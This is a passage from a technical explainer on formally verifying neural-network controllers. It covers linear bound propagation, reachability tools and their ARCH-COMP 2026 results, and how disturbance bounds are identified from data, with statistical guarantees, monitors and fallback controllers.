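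A program that stores separate intervals for x and u gets a very different answer. For x in [−1, 1], it correctly computes that u is in [−0.5, 0.5], but it then adds the two intervals and gets [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. Each step multiplies the half-width by 1.5, so after five steps it is about 7.6.

Both intervals were exact in the first step, so a more precise analysis of the network alone would not have helped. The error comes from adding the intervals, which allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the network returns 0.5 only when x = −1. The intervals do not record that the controller pushes against the state.

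Now suppose the program uses the bound that u is always within 0.01 of −0.5x. The next state is then within 0.01 of 0.5x, so a half-width r becomes 0.5r + 0.01. After five steps, the half-width is about 0.05. A bound on u in terms of x is therefore far more useful here than an exact interval for u, even though the bound is slightly imprecise.

### Linear bounds on a network

CROWN and its successors bound a network's output between two linear functions of its input. The tutorial by Li and colleagues explains how the tool α,β-CROWN does this.

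Each activation function first gets its own pair of lines. If the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number m, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. If z cannot change sign, ReLU is itself linear and needs no approximation.

The program then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each activation with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound depends only on the network's input, and only then inserts the input's range.

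For example, the network

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

computes −0.5x. For x between −1 and 1, replacing both activations gives

x + u ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25,

which is at most 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound on the next state is 1, with α = 0.5 it is 0.75, and with α = 1 it is 0.5, the exact value. All three improve on the 1.5 from separate intervals, but the choice of slope clearly matters. The program can search for a good one, and the α in the tool's name refers to these slopes.

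One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Sines, products and many other functions have similar bounds. For instance, if x and y lie between 0 and 1, their product lies between x + y − 1 and x. The program can therefore treat a discrete-time plant and its network as a single formula and bound the whole step.

The same bounds can support a proof for unlimited time. Li and colleagues treat a disturbance w as one more input with a known range. They look for a function V of the state such that, for some κ between 0 and 1,

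V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) never exceeds a limit v. If V(x) starts at or below some ρ of at least v/κ, it stays there, provided that the inequality holds for all such states and the next state stays inside the box that the verifier checks. For the loop x := 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, one can take V = |x|, ψ = |w| and κ = 0.5. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is then robustly invariant.

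### When splitting pays

If the linear bounds are too loose, the program can split the set of states and bound each piece separately. In the example, splitting at x = 0 ensures that no ReLU input changes sign within either piece. The bounds are then exact for any α, and two pieces are enough for all five steps.

Splitting helps much less with separate intervals, because every piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. Even with 100 equal pieces, the half-width after five steps is about 0.11, more than three times the true value.

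With more variables, it matters which side of the box the program cuts. Suppose a lower bound has the form 10x + y, where x has a range of 0.2 and y a range of 1. The heuristic that Li and colleagues usually prefer cuts x, although y is the longer side, because x can change the bound by 2 and y only by 1. They add that this heuristic does not always give a better result.

To limit computation, the tool first searches for a counterexample and then tries one pass of linear bounds. If neither settles the question, it splits the problem into pieces until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or reaches the time limit. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of these pieces at the same time.

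### Plants that move continuously

Between readings, most plants follow a differential equation, so the program needs a set representation that both the network analysis and the plant analysis can use. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use a simple Taylor model,

c + Az + I,

where z stands for the starting state and time, A is a matrix and I is a box of possible errors. They make CROWN use the same slope for its upper and lower bounds, so that the network's output also has this form. If x = z and u = −0.5z, the program gets x + u = 0.5z, and the tie survives. Between readings it treats u as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.

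Shen and Chou write that earlier tools, including CROWN-Reach, typically put a box around the Taylor model before passing it to CROWN, which discards links between the variables. Their own simplification also loses information, because a matrix cannot describe much curvature. On a quadrotor model, splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the enclosure by 70% and raised computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

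JuliaReach combines Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes for the network. A zonotope can preserve the dependence between the state and the network's output by using the same factor for both, as in x = α₁ and u = −0.5α₁. When JuliaReach approximates an activation function, it adds a new factor for the error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network.

Zhang and Xu's hybrid zonotopes link each starting state to the state t steps later by storing the two as a pair. If the user caps the number of binary factors, the program replaces some ReLUs with the triangle between their upper and lower bounds. It chooses which ones to replace by ranking all uncertain ReLUs in the network by the area of this triangle, which is |l|m/2 for inputs between l and m.

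### Smooth activations and wide sets

Tools that use polynomials need one to approximate each smooth activation. A Taylor polynomial can be very inaccurate on a wide set where a Chebyshev polynomial stays accurate, as in the earlier example from Xie and Alanwar. For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < π.

The limit is tighter for a controller that switches sharply between two modes. If the controller uses the sigmoid of x/τ, its Taylor series around the switching point converges only within a distance of πτ, or 0.31 for τ = 0.1. The limit is wider away from that point, so the Taylor method works worst where the controller switches.

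Xie and Alanwar compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in otherwise identical programs. On four published problems with small networks, both methods proved the specification, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits because the starting sets were too narrow for the choice to matter. The Taylor method failed first when they widened the starting set of TORA, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight must steady. With a sigmoid network, the Taylor method failed at 76 times the published width and the Chebyshev method at 102 times. With a tanh network, they failed at 108 and 181 times.

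In two models without networks, a damped oscillator and one with a smooth gain switch, the Taylor method lost its enclosure after 17 and 21 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev method proved safety. Splitting the starting set also helped the Taylor method, but in the oscillator tests it then needed 1.4 to 3 times as many runs.

Chebyshev polynomials have a limited advantage over the Taylor method, and none for ReLU networks, whose pieces are linear. In several of the models without networks, the widest provable starting set at first appeared 33% to 38% wider with Chebyshev polynomials, but the difference fell to between 9% and 22% after Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor method better error bounds. Their proofs cover a discrete approximation of the plant. A proof for the continuous plant would need bounds on the approximation error and on the plant's behavior between steps.

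### Twelve test problems

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for neural network controllers. In the category's 2026 report, Althoff and colleagues give results for CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks. The table covers three of these tools and 11 of the benchmarks. A number alone is the time in seconds for a proof, "refuted" means the tool found a violation, and a dash means no reported result.

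| Task | Plant variables | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 4 | 3 × 20 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU network | 4 | 3 layers | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 4 | not stated | undecided | 67 | 825 |
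| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | 4 | not stated | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 | refuted, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | not stated | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | undecided | – | undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | undecided |
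| Same robot, training on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | not stated | 227, smaller start | undecided | – |

The quadrotor must climb about one metre and hold its height at the end of five seconds. Its starting position and velocity are each uncertain by 0.4 in every direction. CROWN-Reach divided this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the result only for an uncertainty of 0.004, although its simulations suggested that the controller works for the full set.

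No tool solved the docking problem, in which the spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target. Althoff and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition, but they also report that CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably while the simulations looked stable. For the pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only with a starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four directions, which leaves under 3% of its volume. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so CORA has to join the network to the plant 500 times over ten seconds.

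The twelfth benchmark, VerticalCAS, is an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the network scores nine possible instructions to the pilot and issues the one with the highest score. At each step, CROWN-Reach proves that the same instruction scores highest for every state in the enclosure, so it never has to handle the discontinuity of switching between instructions within an enclosure. The specification requires safety for every acceleration that the pilot may choose, but the tools checked only two cases. In the first, the pilot always picks the middle value, and CORA and CROWN-Reach proved two of four starting climb rates safe and refuted the other two. In the second, the pilot always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together at that moment, and they proved one safe and refuted three. A refutation in either case shows that the system is unsafe, but a proof does not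 cover every sequence of choices.

immrax was often the fastest tool, with 0.12 seconds for the car and 0.04 for TORA with a sigmoid network. It solved an altered problem, however, because it assumes that the network updates its output continuously. This changed the verdict for the single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its safe range in time when the network acts every 0.05 seconds, but under continuous feedback a simulation missed that range. For the rigid body, the 2026 report is inconsistent, since its table lists immrax's result as a refutation and its text describes a proof.

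### What the competition shows

For nine of the 12 benchmarks, at least one tool settled every case in its published form. This is good evidence that current tools can handle small networks controlling plants with up to 12 variables over a few seconds, but little evidence of how well they handle disturbances. Only the unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance, an acceleration error of at most 0.0001, which can change the unicycle's speed by no more than 0.001 over the ten-second horizon. In addition, JuliaReach treated this error as an unknown constant. The other proofs cover uncertainty in the starting state but assume an exact model and exact measurements.

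Althoff and colleagues write that they do not intend to rank the tools. All tools ran on the same hardware, and their code is public, so others can repeat the results. But the participants chose the benchmarks by compromise and, as in the other categories, tuned their tools' settings for each one. An "undecided" result may therefore mean only that nobody found the right settings.

Between 2025 and 2026, the tools improved mostly in speed. Althoff and colleagues list five tools for 2025, and all but NNV took part again in 2026. On the same 12 benchmarks, these four tools produced essentially the same verification results as the year before. After JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model code, its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on TORA with a ReLU network.

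### Training a controller that can be verified

For the obstacle-avoiding robot, the training method greatly affected how long verification took. Two networks of the same size were trained for the same task. The standard one learned from individual states, while the other learned from whole sets of states, with updates that took the entire set into account. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard network, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one.

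Two networks can even behave identically and still differ in this way. The network

u = 10 ReLU(x) − 10.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

also computes −0.5x, so no test could distinguish it from the earlier one. But linear bounds over x between −1 and 1 now put the next state only within 5.25 of zero at best, whatever the slope α, because the errors in the two large terms add up. The true limit is still 0.5. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such cancelling weights.

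Shen and Chou add a penalty for them. During training, their program computes an enclosure of the reachable states and minimises

task error + λ log(1 + V),

where V is the total width of the enclosure over all variables and steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their whole calculation is differentiable, so the program can work out how a small change in each of the network's weights would change V. Early in training, an untrained network can produce enormous enclosures over a long horizon. The program therefore begins with one step and gradually lengthens the horizon.

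The tests used a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, with 1,000 random starting sets. Compared with ordinary training, the enclosures were much tighter, and prediction and tracking accuracy were only slightly lower. This trade-off is encouraging, but both tasks were small and simulated, and the results do not show that the loss of accuracy would stay small on harder ones.

Long horizons remained difficult. Over five times the original horizon, the median enclosure for the quadrotor's controller had 18.6 times the volume of a set estimated by sampling, excluding the 42% of cases in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles into eight pieces in total reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

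The method is fast enough to use while a robot is moving. A planner can simulate many action sequences, enclose the states each could reach, and penalise sequences whose enclosures are large or touch an obstacle. In simulations with large disturbances, this planner with specially trained models succeeded more often than an ordinary planner with ordinary models, but there was little difference when disturbances were small.

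Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a real Kuka robot arm that pushed the T-shaped object. The planner made about ten plans per second, or five when it also refined the best plan using gradients. They describe this test as qualitative and give no success rate, so it shows that the method runs in real time but not that it makes the robot safer. The planner's guarantees hold for a learned model of how the object moves, and the real object may move differently.

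### How small are these networks?

The competition's networks have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The quadrotor's network, among the larger ones that the tools verified, has about 9,300 weights and biases. OpenVLA, a 2024 model that controls robot arms using camera images and written instructions, has about 7 billion, roughly 750,000 times as many. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 inputs.

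Controllers for walking robots are often much smaller, with hundreds of neurons, so size alone would not prevent verification. But they usually have dozens of inputs or more, and the robots' feet strike the ground, which adds jumps to the plant. None of the 12 competition plants has such contacts, and Shen and Chou list contact among the problems their method does not yet handle well. Their program can handle some larger plants. It took 0.2 seconds to enclose two seconds of motion for six linked quadrotors, which together have 72 state variables. The position ranges were on average only 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the enclosure of the hand's horizontal position was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this ratio only to about 1.5.

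## Where does the bound on the perturbation come from, and what if it is wrong?

The proof that a braking car can stop from 20 m/s within 50 m assumes that no disturbance reduces its braking by more than 1 m/s². This bound can come from physics, a component's specification or recordings of the machine, and these sources support different claims about future disturbances.

### Physical limits and specifications

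A physical limit gives the most reliable bound, because it holds whatever the machine does. Gravity reduces a car's braking by about 1 m/s² on a 10% downhill slope, so if slopes are the only disturbance, a bound of 1 m/s² is correct on every road that is no steeper.

A sensor specification can look like a bound on the error but guarantee less. If a data sheet gives an error of 0.5 degrees as one standard deviation, and the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of readings are off by more than 0.5 degrees. A specification may also hold only within a certain temperature range or for a newly calibrated sensor.

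Neither source covers errors in the model itself, such as friction that its equations leave out. Engineers need measurements for those.

### Checking a model against recordings

A model is *reachset-conformant* to a machine if the model's reachable set contains every output the machine can produce, at every time step and in every situation. A safety proof for the model then also holds for the machine. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that in practice one can check this condition only on recorded samples and cannot prove it in general.

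To make a model conformant, an engineer can keep its equations and add disturbances just large enough to explain the recordings. If the whole state is measurable and the model predicts the next state f(x, u), each recorded step gives a residual,

r = recorded next state − f(x, u).

If the model predicts 0.50 and the machine moves to 0.55, the disturbance set must contain the residual, 0.05. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) computes such residuals when it identifies disturbance sets for a pole on a cart.

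*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) finds the disturbance sets with a linear program that keeps the model's reachable sets as small as possible while still accounting for every recording. The same program can also enforce stricter conditions than reachset conformance. *Trace conformance* requires a single run of the model to reproduce each recorded sequence of outputs, and *simulation conformance* requires it to reproduce the states as well.

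The stricter versions matter when a requirement concerns a whole sequence, such as "after an alarm, the arm must stop and stay still". In the experiments, models that were only reachset-conformant reproduced none of the unseen sequences, although their sets were nearly as large as those of the trace-conformant models. Simulation conformance required larger sets, which for a quadrotor were 1.67 times as large per output dimension.

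### What a clean record supports

Suppose 1,000 independent trials show no violation of a bound. If the true violation rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.3%.

This is weak evidence for a controller that acts many times. If each step has a 0.3% chance of violating the bound, independently of the others, 1,000 steps pass without a violation only about 5% of the time. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. For a 95% chance of 1,000 steps without a violation, the violation rate per step must be below about 0.005%, and supporting a rate that low takes about 58,000 trials without a violation.

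An engineer can count whole runs instead of steps. If 59 independent runs of 1,000 steps are all clean, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will be clean. Counting runs takes about as much data as counting steps, but the steps within a run don't have to be independent.

Fitting more widths to the same data weakens the guarantee. Lützow and colleagues prove that a model with d fitted widths and n recorded runs covers a new run with an average probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1). They also bound the share of new runs the model misses, at a chosen confidence. For 1,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.3% if d is 1 and about 0.9% if d is 5. Their pendulum model has five widths. With 500 recorded runs, it covers at least 95% of new runs at a confidence above 99.9999%, but 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recorded runs.

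Real tests often produce far less data. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, fitted six widths to six tests of a car brake at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. The model enclosed both held-out tests. But the formula can guarantee at most 14% average coverage (1 − 6/7), and they write that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests.

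They also prove that connecting conformant models of separate parts produces a conformant model of the whole. For the brake, they connected a neural network that models the hydraulic unit to a simple friction model. The combined model enclosed the recordings, but its sets were wider than those of a model built from knowledge of the hydraulics.

### Enclosing every model that fits the data

Data-driven reachability propagates every model that could have produced the recordings, instead of choosing one. Suppose a system follows x := ax + w, where a is unknown and the noise w is at most 0.1 in size. One recorded step goes from 1 to 0.55, so a lies between 0.45 and 0.65. Another goes from 2 to 1.02, so a lies between 0.46 and 0.56. Both steps together leave the range 0.46 to 0.56, and the next enclosure must contain ax + w for every a in that range and every allowed w. The second step gives a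 narrower range because its starting state is larger relative to the noise.

With several variables, a becomes a matrix. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (Xie, Fawzy and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to store the set of possible matrices. A *matrix zonotope* is a zonotope whose centre and generators are matrices. It is fast, but it lets every noise value vary freely, including in combinations that do not fit any single model. In the example, it would give values of a from 0.458 to 0.578. A *constrained* matrix zonotope excludes these combinations, but it is slow to propagate.

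Xie and colleagues enclose the possible combinations in a simpler set. For a linear system with five variables and 50 recorded steps, the constrained version took 344 seconds to compute the reachable set after five steps. Their method took 0.005 seconds, about as long as the plain matrix zonotope, and gave noticeably smaller sets. In a second system, whose dynamics switch at x₁ = 0, the true states converge, and so did their enclosure, but the plain one diverged.

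All these methods take the noise bound as given. A bound that is slightly too small can be more dangerous than one that is much too small, because the data may not contradict it. Suppose that in the example the true value of a is 0.5, so the two noise values were 0.05 and 0.02. An engineer who assumed a bound of 0.03 would conclude that a lies between 0.52 and 0.525, a range that is 20 times narrower than the correct one and excludes the true value. With an assumed bound of 0.01, no value of a would fit both steps, so the engineer would know the bound was wrong.

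### Probabilistic enclosures and conformal prediction

Modares and colleagues start with a deliberately wide guess at the bound and use recordings to narrow it, so they do not need an exact bound. They assume that each disturbance is the sum of a bounded part and a Gaussian (normally distributed) part. For a chosen δ, they cut off the Gaussian part so that the resulting set contains each disturbance with probability at least 1 − δ. If the disturbances are independent, the basic version of their enclosure is valid up to step k with probability at least (1 − δ)^(k+1). The extra factor of 1 − δ allows for error in the estimated model.

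With δ = 0.05, this guarantee falls to 34% after 20 steps. For one Gaussian variable, however, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 moves the cut-off only from 2.0 to about 4.1 standard deviations and gives a 95% guarantee for 1,000 steps. Without the Gaussian assumption, a similar claim took 58,000 clean trials. The assumption replaces missing data about extreme disturbances, so the guarantee can fail if large gusts are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

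*Conformal prediction* needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It sorts a model's errors on calibration examples and uses one of the largest as the bound. With 99 examples, the next error exceeds the 95th smallest with probability at most 5%. This guarantee requires the new example to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. Successive steps of one run are usually not exchangeable, so for a controller each example should be a whole run.

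The 5% is also an average, so an unlucky calibration set can do worse. Lützow and colleagues compared two methods on 200 runs of a simulated quadrotor. Their own method used all the runs to fit the disturbance sets, while the conformal version held back 12 to set the final scale. Their method guaranteed at least 90% coverage with 86% confidence, compared with 72% confidence for the conformal version. In 50 repetitions, coverage never fell below 90% with their method, but fell below it up to 12 times with the conformal version.

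| Source of the bound | What it assumes about the future | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The limit still applies | Every run |
| All models that fit the data | The noise stays within the assumed bound and the system keeps the assumed form | Every run |
| Fitted conformant model | New runs come from the same conditions as the recordings | A minimum share of runs, with a stated confidence |
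| Probabilistic enclosure | Disturbances are bounded plus Gaussian, within the initial guess | A minimum probability, which falls with each step |
| Conformal prediction | New runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | A minimum share of runs, on average |

### Where a bound is hardest to defend

A controller that uses camera images would need a bound on how much an image can change, but no agreed distance between images matches changes in the scene. If a camera views black and white stripes, each one pixel wide in the image, and shifts by one pixel, every pixel changes from one extreme to the other, although the scene is the same. A distant pedestrian may fill only 200 of the 50,176 pixels in a small image. A bound that allows the harmless shift therefore also allows the pedestrian to appear or disappear, whether it limits the largest change in any pixel or the average change.

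One alternative is to treat the camera and its network as a single sensor and bound the error in its output, such as the distance to the next car. A more accurate second sensor can be used to measure that error. But fog or low sun can spoil every estimate for minutes at a time, so thousands of images from one drive may provide little more evidence than one independent trial.

A learned model of the plant can be accurate on its training data and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the true system is x := 0.5x + x³, and every recorded state lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The cubic term is then at most 0.001 in magnitude, so the model x := 0.5x with a disturbance of up to 0.001 fits every recording. The model predicts that a state starting at 1 will shrink almost to zero, but the true state goes to 1.5 and then to 4.1. More recordings from the same range would not reveal this error, but they would make the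 engineer more confident in the model.

Shen and Chou's planner accounts for sensing errors, model errors and disturbances by putting a box of assumed size around the estimated starting state. But a model error can recur at every step. If an object slides 1 cm further per step than the model predicts, a box that extends 3 cm in each direction may cover the error for only three steps. Frequent replanning from new measurements limits this build-up.

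Other agents react to the controller, so a new controller can make old data misleading. Suppose the car ahead never brakes harder than 4 m/s² in any recording. A following car that can always brake at 4 m/s² would then need only its reaction distance as a gap. But if the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², it stops from 20 m/s in 25 m, while the follower needs 50 m, so the gap must be at least 25 m. Other drivers may cut into a gap of that size, which they had no room to do in recordings with shorter gaps.

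The same problem can occur without other agents. When Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, the pressure built up faster and partly left the old model's reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

### Wider bounds, monitors and fallbacks

After changing the brake controller, Lützow and colleagues used one new test to widen the bounds. The width for the pressure response rose from 1.30 to 1.71, and the width for the torque error rose from 0.27 to 0.73. They also suggest adding a margin based on engineering judgement when no new data exist, but such a margin gives no statistical guarantee.

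Wider bounds produce larger reachable sets, which lead to more false alarms or more cautious controllers. In quadrotor experiments by Lützow and colleagues, allowing for errors from linearising the model raised coverage from about 70% to 96% at the highest disturbance level, but made the sets 1.3 times as large.

A monitor checks the assumption while the machine runs, for example by comparing each residual with the bound. It can raise an alarm only after a violation, and someone must choose how sensitive it should be. With a violation rate of 0.3% and ten readings per second, an alarm at every violation would sound about every 33 seconds. If the monitor waits for three violations in a row and violations are independent, alarms come about every 43 days. But three readings take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 6 m. A monitor cannot detect what its sensors miss, such as a pedestrian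 whom the camera network fails to detect.

When the alarm sounds, a fallback controller can take over, usually a simple one that engineers have verified under a wider bound. It must do so while it can still keep the system safe. Suppose the car's fallback is full braking, verified for a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s². From 20 m/s, it needs the 57 m calculated earlier to stop the car. Detection takes another 6 m, so the fallback can guarantee a stop in time only if the violation begins at least 63 m before the obstacle.

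The monitor lets the car keep a shorter distance if the steeper slope shows up early, but if the slope might not steepen until the last moment, the car must always keep the longer distance. A fallback also allows the main controller to be a large network that nobody can verify. But the fallback itself needs a correct model, which the braking in the earlier racing-car tests did not have.

### When the bound is exceeded

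The statistical guarantees limit how often the perturbation exceeds its bound, but not by how much. Many violations are harmless. The earlier loop x := 0.5x + w keeps x within 0.2 of zero while w is at most 0.1 in size. If w reaches 0.5 once, x moves to at most 0.6 and then shrinks again. Even if w stays at 0.5 forever, x never reaches 1. Input-to-state safety describes this kind of gradual loss of safety for barrier functions.

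If the analysis is robust to changes in the disturbance bound, and the enclosure lies some positive distance from the bad set, the verdict still holds when the disturbance exceeds the bound by a small enough amount. The definition of robustness does not specify that amount. In the earlier system ẋ = −arctan x + w, a state that starts at 0 stays within 14.1 of zero if w is at most 1.5 in size. If the bad states begin at 20, the system stays safe only up to a disturbance of 1.52, which is 1.4% above the bound. At 1.57 the state can get close to 1,256, and at 1.58 it can grow without limit. An engineer would have to repeat the analysis with wider bounds to find this out.

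Robustness doesn't help if the model has the wrong structure, because it is defined by comparing a model only with slightly altered versions of itself. The thermostat from the first section is safe as long as the rate of heating or cooling deviates from the model by less than 1.2 degrees per hour. If the relay sticks and the heater stays on, a room at 22 degrees warms by 0.8 degrees per hour, while the model predicts that it cools by 1.2. The deviation is 2 degrees per hour, so the proof does not apply. Raising the bound to 2 would not help, because even a working thermostat would then count as unsafe. The engineer has to add the stuck relay to the model as a new mode and give the machine a way to respond to it, such as a second switch that cuts the heater's power at 21.5 degrees.
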